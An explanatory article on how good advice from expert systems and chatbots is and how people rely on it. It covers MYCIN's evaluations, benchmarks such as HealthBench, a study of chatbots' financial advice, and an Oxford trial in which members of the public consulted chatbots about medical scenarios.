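# The quality of advice from expert systems and how much weight users should give it

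## What does it mean to take advice from an expert system?

An expert system is a computer system that people consult for advice they would otherwise seek from a human expert, such as a doctor, lawyer or financial planner. The term came into general use around 1975, and in its older, narrower sense it means a program that reasons with rules written by hand. Most people who consult a computer for advice today use a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. With either kind of system, the user decides what to do with the advice, and following bad advice or ignoring good advice can do harm.

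### From hand-written rules to language models

The classic expert system has two main parts. A knowledge base stores the information the program relies on, mostly as conditional statements of the form "if there is evidence that A and B are true ..." An inference engine applies those statements to a particular case. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began building in the early 1970s, advised physicians on diagnosing infections and choosing drugs to treat them.

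*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that the engine can work through the rules in either direction. Forward chaining starts from the data. Given A, and the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", the engine concludes C. Backward chaining, MYCIN's main method, starts from the goal. To find out about C, the engine looks for a rule that concludes C, which requires B. It then looks for a rule that concludes B, which requires A, and asks the user about A. A MYCIN consultation therefore asked the physician a series of questions and gave advice at the end.

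MYCIN's rules were heuristics, meaning rules of judgement that often work but are not guaranteed to. Its makers saw little choice, since few medical problems have a solution procedure that is both practical and certain to be right. A program of this kind could therefore run exactly as intended and still give wrong advice. But the specialists who supplied the medical knowledge could follow and criticise a chain of rules, and the makers added a component that explained the program's reasoning to the physician.

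Language models fill the same role, but they learn from training text instead of following rules written out with a specialist, so users have no list of rules to read. Physicians knew that MYCIN dealt with infections, whereas a chatbot will also answer questions about mortgages and tenancy law. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) argues that this versatility can create an illusion of universal competence and hide the areas where a model is weak. Many people who ask a chatbot about their health also lack the medical training that MYCIN's intended users, physicians, could draw on to judge its advice.

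Many US adults use AI chatbots for health information. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. The health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

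OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT healthcare questions every day. In the company's own survey, three in five US adults said they had used AI tools for health in the past three months, nearly double Pew's figure for any use at all. Some of the gap may come from wording, since "AI tools" covers more than chatbots, but Pew's number is safer to quote because Pew describes its survey as representative of the adult population.

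Fewer figures are available for financial and legal advice. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports a Gallup study in which 18% of the US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had asked an AI tool. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled conversations with the company's model Claude and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance. Of those, 27% concerned health and wellness and 11% personal finance. Legal questions were not among the four largest topics, so they made up a smaller share than finance, but they included high-stakes matters such as immigration.

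### Advice leaves the decision with the user

Automation is a wider category than advice. An autopilot flies the aircraft, and a lending program that rejects an application with no person involved has made a decision. Advice, by contrast, changes nothing until somebody acts on it. Psychologists who study advice between people call the person who decides the judge and the person who offers an opinion the advisor. The judge has the last word but need not outrank the advisor or know more. The same description fits a person consulting a chatbot.

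In practice, it can be hard to distinguish a system that advises from one that decides. If a doctor signs every recommendation without reading it, the doctor has only formal authority, and the system is in effect deciding how patients are treated.

There is also no sharp line between advice and information. Anthropic counted a conversation as guidance only when someone asked what they themselves should do, and excluded requests for facts or general opinions. This rule is workable for sorting transcripts, but it probably misses a good deal of advice-seeking, because a person who asks for the warning signs of a stroke may be deciding whether to call an ambulance.

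### One headache, three questions

Suppose a woman wakes at night with a severe headache. She describes it to a chatbot and asks whether she needs urgent care. The chatbot replies that it sounds like a migraine and can wait until morning.

The quality of this advice depends on her symptoms and on how well the system handles cases like hers, not on her opinion of the chatbot. What happens that night doesn't show whether the advice was good, because she could get worse after advice to wait that was sound given what she typed, or recover after careless advice.

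A user's opinion of how good the advice is may rest on earlier answers that proved right, or only on the confident tone of the current one. Surveys measure such opinions well. Among the people in Pew Research Center's sample who use chatbots for health, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too helpful or not at all helpful. These figures don't measure accuracy, since someone who received false reassurance about a harmless complaint and got better anyway would have every reason to call it helpful.

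She can go back to sleep, ring a nurse or drive to a hospital, and her choice depends on more than whether she believes the advice. She might believe the chatbot and go in anyway because her husband insists, or doubt it and stay at home because the nearest emergency department is an hour away. Such circumstances are common. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, and Anthropic found people telling Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

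### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is whether the user follows the advice, shifts towards it or rejects it.

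Lee and See use a sequence from social psychology to connect trust and reliance. Users' beliefs about a system, such as that it was right last time or that it knows about migraines, shape their attitude towards it, which is trust. Trust shapes their intention to rely on the system, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. Other factors also affect reliance, including workload, lack of time, the effort of using the system and users' confidence in their own ability, so trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. A researcher who treats observed reliance as trust will therefore attribute to the user's attitude effects that were caused by something else, such as a deadline.

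The Gallup study gives a rough illustration. About three-quarters of Americans had sought financial guidance, and 18% of those had used AI, or around 13% of all adults. Yet only 3% of adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise, so most of the people who asked an AI tool about money must have done so without great confidence in it. They may still have had some, since up to three in ten adults did. These figures measure how many people consulted AI. Kemp gives no figure for how many then relied on it by doing what it suggested.

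Lee and See use the word "resolution" for how finely a person's trust tracks differences in what a system can do. Someone with poor resolution might trust a chatbot about equally on headaches, drug doses and tax law, even if it performs very differently on them. Their trust could be about right on average but wrong for nearly every question they ask.

### Relying too much and relying too little

The standard terms for relying too much or too little on a system come from research on workplace automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect or underuse. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and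 lost part of their potential benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse, which can look like stubbornness, to false alarms, and trace those alarms to designers who overlook how rare the danger is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one headache in a thousand signals an emergency, and that a system flags 99% of the emergencies and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless cases. Out of a thousand headaches, it will flag about one real emergency and fifty harmless ones. A user who has learned to ignore the warnings will be right about fifty times in fifty-one, but the one mistake may be fatal, so it matters a great deal how readily the designer makes the system sound the alarm.

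They also use the term "automation abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people who will work with the result. This can lead to both misuse and disuse, so users are not always at fault when they rely on a system too much or too little.

Over-reliance means following a system's advice more than its reliability warrants, and under-reliance means following it less than that. Many researchers use a simpler definition of over-reliance, which Ibrahim and colleagues give as adopting an output that is wrong, or delegating to a system when one should not. The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a system answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, the user alone would answer 70 correctly, and the user can't tell which five of the system's answers are wrong. The user does best by following the system every time. The simpler definition counts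 five instances of over-reliance, while the first counts none, because the system's reliability warrants following it on every question.

Automation bias is people's tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, even when that evidence is correct. The tendency is distinct from the errors it may cause. The woman with the headache would show this bias if she had a fever and a stiff neck, knew these were warning signs, and went back to bed because the chatbot had said migraine. Psychologists call this an error of commission, because she acted on wrong advice. They would call it an error of omission if she failed to check for such signs because the chatbot had not mentioned them.

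Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. Someone who ignores chatbots, doctors and relatives alike therefore under-relies on all of them but is not averse to algorithms in particular. Ibrahim and colleagues list several possible sources of under-reliance, including past errors by the machine, reasoning that the user cannot follow, general discomfort with automation and overconfidence in one's own ability. Some of these, such as overconfidence, can also lead people to reject human advice.

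### Answer, advice, answer again

Most experiments on taking advice from expert systems use a simple design borrowed from research on advice between people. A participant reads a case and records an answer, then sees the system's advice and can keep or change the answer. For example, participants might read a description of headache symptoms, mark it "urgent" or "can wait", see the system's recommendation, and mark it again. The experimenters know the correct answer and can arrange for some of the advice to be wrong.

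Participants answer once before seeing the advice and again afterward so that researchers can tell whether it influenced them. If a participant gave only one answer and it matched the advice, they might have given the same answer without it. The informative cases are those where the participant's first answer differs from the system's. A participant who keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice has passed up help, while one who drops a right answer for wrong advice has been misled. Researchers can count how often people switch or, when the answers are numbers, compute the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

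This design has produced much of the evidence on how people use machine advice, but it fits the use of a chatbot at home less well. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the studies multiplied around 2020 and mostly used systems that predict a single label, while the few that tested language models largely asked people to judge statements true or false. A person at home with a chatbot often has no first answer to record. Having to commit to one may change what people do, since they may feel some pull to defend it. A chatbot's reply is also seldom a single label. It may tell the woman to take a painkiller, to wait until morning, and to go to hospital at once if her neck stiffens, and she can follow the first two parts and forget the third.

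## How is the quality of a system's advice judged?

*The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by MYCIN's makers about their attempts to test the program, points out that people tend to build expert systems for fields where decisions depend on judgement. For example, when a doctor has to choose drugs for an infection before the laboratory has identified it, there is no worked answer to check the choice against, and another good doctor might choose differently. An evaluator therefore has to choose a reference standard, meaning whatever will count as the correct answer, before scoring any advice.

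### Outcomes, expert approval and written criteria

One way to judge advice is to compare it with what later turned out to be true. This suits diagnosis, where the correct answer is often established eventually. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares AI models on medical tasks, includes a test of 312 cases adapted from the published case records of Massachusetts General Hospital. The models see each patient's history and test results without the final diagnosis. An answer passes only if its main diagnosis matches the published one and the case supports every other diagnosis it gives.

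Outcomes are a poorer guide to advice about what to do. MYCIN's makers imagined a case in which the program recommends drugs against four possible bacteria and the laboratory then finds a fifth, so rare that no specialist expected it. Marking that advice wrong would penalise the program for missing something nobody could have known. Luck also affects how patients fare, as it would for the woman with the headache. Its effects would average out over thousands of patients, but they would first have to be treated on the advice of an untested program.

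MYCIN's makers counted its advice as correct if it agreed with that of specialists who had the same information, even if both turned out to be wrong. An evaluator can apply this standard immediately and without risk to patients. But it can't identify advice that is better than the experts' own, because experts who share a mistaken belief will mark down a system that avoids the mistake.

In many evaluations of language models, experts now write down in advance what a good answer to a particular question should contain, and a person or a program checks each answer against the list. This makes marking cheaper and lets outsiders see what a score is based on. The criteria still come from experts, though, and an answer gets no credit for strengths they didn't foresee.

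### The three MYCIN studies

Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's developers, reported the program's first formal test in his 1974 dissertation. Five faculty members and fellows in Stanford's infectious disease division reviewed its advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood and approved of just under 75% of it. The MYCIN team found this encouraging but suspiciously low for an expert, and did not know how high a score was possible. The evaluators knew they were judging a computer, and there were signs that they held it to a stricter standard than they would a human colleague. Because they worked where the program was built, they might also have shared local prescribing habits that doctors elsewhere would reject.

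For the second study, the team recruited ten evaluators, five of them from outside Stanford, and gave them the patients' charts up to the moment of decision. Some took more than a year to reply, despite a small fee. The team had improved MYCIN's rules considerably since the first study, but approval was again about 75%. The evaluators still knew the advice came from a program. One remarked that the computer had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was and that a doctor would have to see such a patient to judge, though a human consultant working from the same chart would have had the same handicap.

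The third study dealt with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes its two-phase design. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods first picked ten difficult and varied cases from hospital records. Seven Stanford physicians and a medical student read a summary of each case and prescribed treatment. They had no time limit and could use any reference books. MYCIN prescribed treatment from the same summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received counted as a tenth prescription.

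Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on treating meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. Yu and colleagues put the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and didn't tell the specialists that one prescriber was a program. Each specialist marked every prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable, which produced 800 ratings. The first two categories counted as approval.

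| Prescriber | Approving ratings (of 80) | Cases approved by a majority (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
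| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's 65% was lower than its earlier scores but a much better result, because the five faculty members averaged only 55.5%. Without their scores for comparison, readers would have known only that specialists rejected a third of MYCIN's advice. The team had originally wanted 90% approval before letting doctors use MYCIN on patients, but Stanford's specialists scored far below that themselves. Blinding made the comparison fair, since evaluators could not mark MYCIN more harshly for being a computer. It is impossible to tell how much difference blinding made, because the disease, the cases and the evaluators all changed at the same time.

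The last column of the table uses a different standard from the first two. It counts the cases in which the drugs would have failed against the pathogen the laboratory eventually found. Faculty member 5 never missed a pathogen but came second to last in approval, while faculty member 1 missed one and came second. A doctor can avoid misses by prescribing widely. The physicians who had treated the patients gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. The pathogen count leaves out the harm from unneeded drugs, which can have toxic effects and lead to further infections.

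Expert approval partly reflects differences in style among experts. In one case MYCIN recommended penicillin, which would have worked, and four of the eight specialists had also chosen it. The other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rejected MYCIN's advice.

With only ten cases, each one carried eight ratings, or ten percentage points of a prescriber's score, so a different result on one case could have erased MYCIN's 9.5-point lead over the faculty average. Its lead over the best faculty member was two ratings out of 80. The pathogen count is even less reliable, because five of the seven misses came from a single patient with tuberculous meningitis. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but one of them was a student who scored 30%, so the test doesn't show that MYCIN beat the specialists.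 It is safer to conclude that the program's drug choices on hard cases were about as good as the specialists'.

Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, later used the 800 ratings to measure how often the specialists agreed with each other. Two specialists chosen at random agreed 59% of the time on whether a prescription was acceptable. That is barely better than chance, since the specialists approved just over half of all prescriptions, and two people approving at random at that rate would agree about 50% of the time. In 22 instances, a specialist also gave different verdicts on identical treatments for the same patient, possibly because the specialists had considered the doses when they should have judged only the drugs.

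Letsinger also used the ratings to score the specialists' own recommendations. The specialists averaged about 70%, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN. They may have had an advantage, because they could look through the ten prescriptions before writing their own. Still, MYCIN outscored every human whose prescriptions the specialists rated, so it probably had little room left to improve by this measure.

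### Scoring language models against a list

A specialist can accept or reject a drug regimen as a whole. A chatbot's reply about a headache is harder to judge that way, because it may contain an explanation, a recommendation and some warnings, some good and some bad. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, therefore gives each conversation its own list of criteria, each worth a certain number of points. It took 262 physicians to build, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods. The criteria cover accuracy, safety and completeness. They also cover whether the answer sends people to a doctor when it should, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*.

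Suppose a reply to the woman with the headache earns 10 points for naming fever and a stiff neck as reasons to go to hospital at once, 5 for asking how suddenly the pain began and 3 for plain language. It loses 8 for telling her she can wait without mentioning any warning signs. A reply that says only that it sounds like a migraine and can wait until morning gets 3 points for plain language and loses 8. A reply that mentions the warning signs in plain language but doesn't ask how suddenly the pain began gets 13 out of 18, or 72%. Despite that fairly high score, it omits the most important question for some patients, because a headache that starts within seconds can mean bleeding in the brain.

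HealthBench no longer distinguishes between the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores between 55.8 and 58.3 out of 100 for five of the company's models, and warns that the test is close to a "noise ceiling", beyond which differences in score mean little. *InclusionMed* tested eight models of very different strength on HealthBench and dropped it because their scores were too close together. None of the tests the project kept was designed mainly for advice to patients and the public.

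OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional, which contains 525 conversations based on questions from clinicians. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 64.7 on it, compared with 60.5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which OpenAI tested itself, and 52.1 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The announcement gives Astra 63.4, a figure OpenAI corrected after finding that it had set up the test wrongly, so a gap of a point or two isn't a good reason to choose one model over another.

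Answers earn partial credit, so a score of 64.7 doesn't mean that 65% of them were right. The test is also deliberately hard. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that about a third of the conversations came from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and that the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5.

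Long answers have an advantage under this kind of marking, as doctors who prescribed several drugs did in the pathogen count. A longer answer is likely to meet more criteria, whether or not the extra text helps the reader. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 on HealthBench Professional, and adds points for shorter answers. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the adjustment lowered its score by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7.

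As in the third MYCIN study, the human score helps in interpreting the others. Physicians who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7, according to Becker's Physician Leadership. An earlier model, GPT-5.4, scored 59.0 when it ran in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff. This is good evidence that models' answers can meet physicians' criteria better than physicians' own answers do. It is weaker evidence that models give better advice, because a doctor answering a colleague may leave out things they both know, and answers scored against a list of criteria earn no credit for what they leave unsaid. OpenAI also built the test on which its own models scored well.

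GPT-5.4 scored only 48.1 outside the clinicians' version, so the same model's score can differ by 11 points depending on the product it is used in. Members of the public using the ordinary chatbot can't assume that the higher score applies.

### Models as markers

Physicians would take a very long time to check thousands of answers against their lists, so another language model usually does it. GPT-4.1 marks the answers in HealthBench, and GPT-5.4 marks those in HealthBench Professional. How much error this adds depends partly on how well doctors agree with one another. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) cites results from MedHELM, a set of tests covering 121 medical tasks, in which a panel of models marked the answers. The panel's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with clinicians' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the clinicians' ratings had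 a correlation of 0.43 with one another. The models predicted a clinician's rating about as well as another clinician would, but neither did so very well, and agreement was similarly limited among the MYCIN specialists, at 59%.

The wording of criteria affects how consistently markers can apply them. *ExecRubrics* (2026) draws on older research on school assessment, which found that markers interpret vague criteria differently or fall back on their overall impression. A marker needs much less judgment to apply "names a stiff neck as a reason to go to hospital" than "gives appropriate safety advice".

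The accuracy of the marking also depends on who writes the criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes an experiment in which the same model wrote the criteria and did the marking, and the scores came out too high. In another experiment, replacing criteria written by models with criteria written by experts made the marking about 27% more accurate. HealthBench avoids this problem because physicians wrote its criteria.

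A model that marks answers might still favour those that resemble its own. Two of the tests in *InclusionMed* measure medical reasoning, and OpenAI models mark both. One of these markers, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also tested. OpenAI's two strongest models came first and second in reasoning, with 58.7 and 58.3, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 55.4. On tasks that models had to carry out, where software checks much of the result, the same two OpenAI models scored about ten points below the leader. This may be because OpenAI's models are better at reasoning than at carrying out tasks, or because the markers gave OpenAI's answers higher marks than they deserved. Marking the answers again with another company's model would help to show which explanation is right.

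### How chatbots failed 57% of financial questions

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that AI chatbots get financial questions wrong 57% of the time. The figure comes from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn is a British company that sells AI software to financial advice firms, so it would benefit if free chatbots looked unreliable.

Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that Saturn put 121 questions on subjects such as pensions, mortgages, student loans and inheritance tax to 18 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Saturn asked each model every question five times, which gave more than 10,000 answers. The headline figure excludes one model that is no longer available.

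An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. A reply that explained a pension rule correctly but left out a deadline failed, as did one that invented the rule. Of the failures, 18.4% were missing figures, limits or deadlines, 37.1% were incomplete in some other way, 6.1% invented rules and 2.3% used out-of-date rules.

If each failed answer falls under one heading, about 32% of all answers failed only because they left something out, and about 3.5% failed because they invented a rule. "Wrong 57% of the time" suggests that most answers contained false statements, which this breakdown doesn't support. Omissions should still count as failures, because someone who never hears about a deadline can lose as much money as someone who hears the wrong date. Ignoring them would have raised the share of correct answers to three-quarters.

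Strict marking lowers scores in medicine too. PhysicianBench, one of the tests in *InclusionMed*, has models work through 100 patients' electronic records, with an average of nearly seven checkpoints per case. The ten leading models together passed 86% of the checkpoints, but the median score was 50% when a case counted as a success only if the model passed all its checkpoints. In finance, AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* lists a test on which the best model in August 2026 scored 60.6% with partial credit and 50.9% when every part had to be right. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test with 30 criteria per case, uses a rule between these two and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than a set number of criteria.

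Strict marking can't fully explain Saturn's results, however. The pass rate was 54% on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 12% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules and exact figures. The best model, a paid version of Claude Opus 5, passed 61% overall and about a third of the hard questions. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, which is a problem for people who use a chatbot because they can't afford an adviser.

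Randall reports no score for human advisers marked in the same way, so readers cannot tell how much of the shortfall in the 57% figure any competent adviser would share. MYCIN's makers had much the same problem with their 75%. AllMind describes a test in which professionals outscored all four AI systems at writing investment research reports, averaging 2.84 on a four-point scale against 2.31 for the best system. However, automated markers did most of the scoring, and investment research is quite different from advice about a household's pension.

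Exam results can make chatbots look like much better advisers than they are. The Decoder's *Reasoning models now ace all three CFA exam levels* reports that AI models can pass every stage of a demanding qualification for financial analysts, with Gemini 3.0 Pro scoring 97.6% at the first level. An exam question supplies the facts that matter and usually has one right answer, but someone asking about their pension may not know which facts matter, so a good adviser has to find out.

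### What an average hides

*InclusionMed* breaks down the HealthBench Professional scores of its ten leading models by type of task. The median was 69.1 for communicating with patients, 48.8 for safety and ethics, and 47.0 for medical calculations. Among the specialties, obstetrics and gynaecology had the highest median, at 60.6, and psychiatry the lowest, at 49.4. Individual models' scores varied more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked sixth of 22 overall but scored only 21.0 in safety and ethics and 30.0 in psychiatry, where GPT-6 Astra scored 70.2. Some of these categories are small (the project's five tests together contain only 32 tasks on patient communication), so the scores are approximate. Even so, someone with a question about psychiatric medication would learn little from DeepSeek's overall rank.

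Patients can see how clearly an answer is written but usually can't check its arithmetic. If a system writes better than it calculates, patients who judge all of an answer by its clarity will tend to overrate the answer.

Averages also count errors equally, even when their consequences differ enormously. *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) describes two mistakes from Saturn's tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave pension advice that could have led to a £17,500 tax charge, and a Gemini model wrongly told a borrower that a break from mortgage payments would not affect their credit score. Each counts as one failure, the same as a missing figure. Points can reflect severity better than pass or fail if the experts deduct enough for dangerous errors. But a model can also earn back the points it loses for a dangerous sentence by adding several helpful ones, which don't undo the harm to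 a patient who acts on the dangerous one.

Omissions are easy for users to miss, because nothing in the answer looks wrong and people have no reason to look up a risk they have never heard of. When the consumer organisation Which? put personal finance and legal questions to chatbots, Gemini failed to suggest getting legal advice before going to the small claims court, TechRound reports. In the same tests, ChatGPT said that travel insurance is compulsory for visits to Europe's Schengen area, which is untrue for UK residents who don't need a visa. That mistake is easier to catch, because a traveller could look up the rule.

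A related weakness is failing to ask for information. *InclusionMed* sorted the criteria in HealthBench Professional into eight types, and seven of the ten leading models scored lowest on gathering and clarifying information. MYCIN was unlikely to have this problem, because its method of reasoning made it ask for each fact a rule required. A chatbot can answer the woman with the headache immediately, using only what she typed.

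Finally, a language model may give different answers to the same question, so Saturn asked each one five times. A pass rate of 60% could mean that a model always gets the same 60% of questions right, or that it gets every question right three times out of five. A user who asked the second model again would often notice the disagreement and have a reason to be careful, but the first model would repeat its wrong answer, which might make it more convincing.

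Repeating a question in identical words also can't show what happens when someone phrases it differently. One person may write "the worst headache of my life" and another with the same symptoms "a bad headache", and the first could be told to go to hospital and the second to rest in bed. At least one of them would have received bad advice, and a test that used only the first wording would have missed it. Real users also leave out details that test questions include, as researchers in an Oxford trial found when they had members of the public consult the chatbots.

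## Does good advice lead users to good decisions?

Tests such as HealthBench score a system's answers but don't measure what people do after reading them. Many people consult chatbots when they are deciding what to do. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on how urgently to seek care, cites a KFF survey in which 41% of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

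### The Oxford trial

In autumn 2024, a team led from the University of Oxford tested whether chatbots help members of the public make such decisions (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses, including gallstones, pneumonia and a sudden severe headache from bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

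The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, asked each to play the patient in up to two scenarios, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups could chat for as long as they liked with a language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. Naming any one condition on the doctors' lists counted as correct.

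The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group named one in a little under half of its answers, with odds 1.76 times those of the people using models. It was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions that the doctors had flagged.

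The chatbot groups and the control group did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right care. Participants chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

Choosing the right care matters more to a patient than naming the illness, and the models' own advice on care was a large part of the problem. Someone who followed every one of the models' direct answers would still have gone to the wrong place, or wrongly stayed at home, in 44% of cases. The gap between the models alone and the people using them was about 12 percentage points for choosing care, compared with 60 for identifying conditions.

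Users' opinions of the chatbots were a poor guide to these results. After the trial, participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had been no better at choosing care and had recognised fewer of the conditions.

### Where the right answer went missing

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions and found that the models had sometimes failed to mention them and users had sometimes failed to pick them up.

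| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a user | Chose the right care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The drop from the first column to the second comes largely from symptoms that users left out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned further symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario reported severe stomach pains but not their location or frequency, and the model suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

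The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Another recommended calling the Australian emergency number. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail.

GPT-4o also gave two people opposite advice about the headache scenario. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and discomfort in bright light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room. It told the other to rest in a dark room and consider a painkiller. Sudden onset is an important clue, so the replies could reasonably differ in urgency, but the symptoms they shared were worrying enough that the model should have asked how the headache began.

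More of the loss came when users went from the models' suggestions to a final answer. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, yet at most 34.5% of users' final answers contained one. So at least half of the users who were shown a relevant condition left it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better at choosing among the suggestions than if they had picked at random.

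### Too little reliance as well as too much

Much of what went wrong in the trial was that participants left out correct suggestions from the chatbot, rather than that they believed it too readily. Under the scoring rule, a participant who copied out every condition the chatbot mentioned would have been right about 69% of the time, twice as often as real participants were, although such a list would not have told them which condition to act on.

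Other participants made the opposite error and wrote down a wrong suggestion from the chatbot. When asked to justify their choice, one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another appeared to have withheld information on purpose, to check the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

The trial can't show how common each error was, because participants didn't record an answer before consulting the chatbot. Another trial, in China, planned to have 6,360 adults read a short case, guess the diagnosis and the urgency, consult either the language model DeepSeek or a search engine, and then answer again (registry record reproduced in Syfrah, 2025). The researchers finished in July 2025, but the record, last updated that November, lists no results.

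### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often use questions from medical licensing exams to check a model before release. Bean and colleagues selected 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with its users' results on each scenario. The exam scores were higher in 56 of 60 comparisons and largely unrelated to how well users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

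Exam questions don't test the two steps at which the trial's participants went wrong. They supply the relevant facts, as the questions in the financial analysts' exam do, so the model doesn't depend on a user to provide them. The model also doesn't have to make a worried reader understand which of three possibilities to take seriously.

The researchers then tried a cheaper substitute for human participants. They had GPT-4o play the patient in each scenario and consult each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right care in 57.3%, much better than people did on both. Their choices of care were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 pairings of a model with a scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. Their scores on a scenario only weakly predicted how often real people would choose the right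 care, and didn't predict at all how often they would name a relevant condition.

One likely reason is that a language model playing a patient reports symptoms in an orderly way and reads the whole reply. Real participants asked leading questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and forgot things. A developer who tests a chatbot only on simulated patients could easily miss both problems.

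### Would newer models do better?

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were already old when the trial was published. According to The Star, OpenAI replied that it had since retired the model in the study, and that its current models were significantly better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

More medical knowledge alone would not have helped much with naming conditions, since the old models already identified them 95% of the time when they had the facts. Follow-up questions are more promising because they can bring out the missing symptoms. Better advice could make a large difference to the choice of care, where the old models were right little more than half the time.

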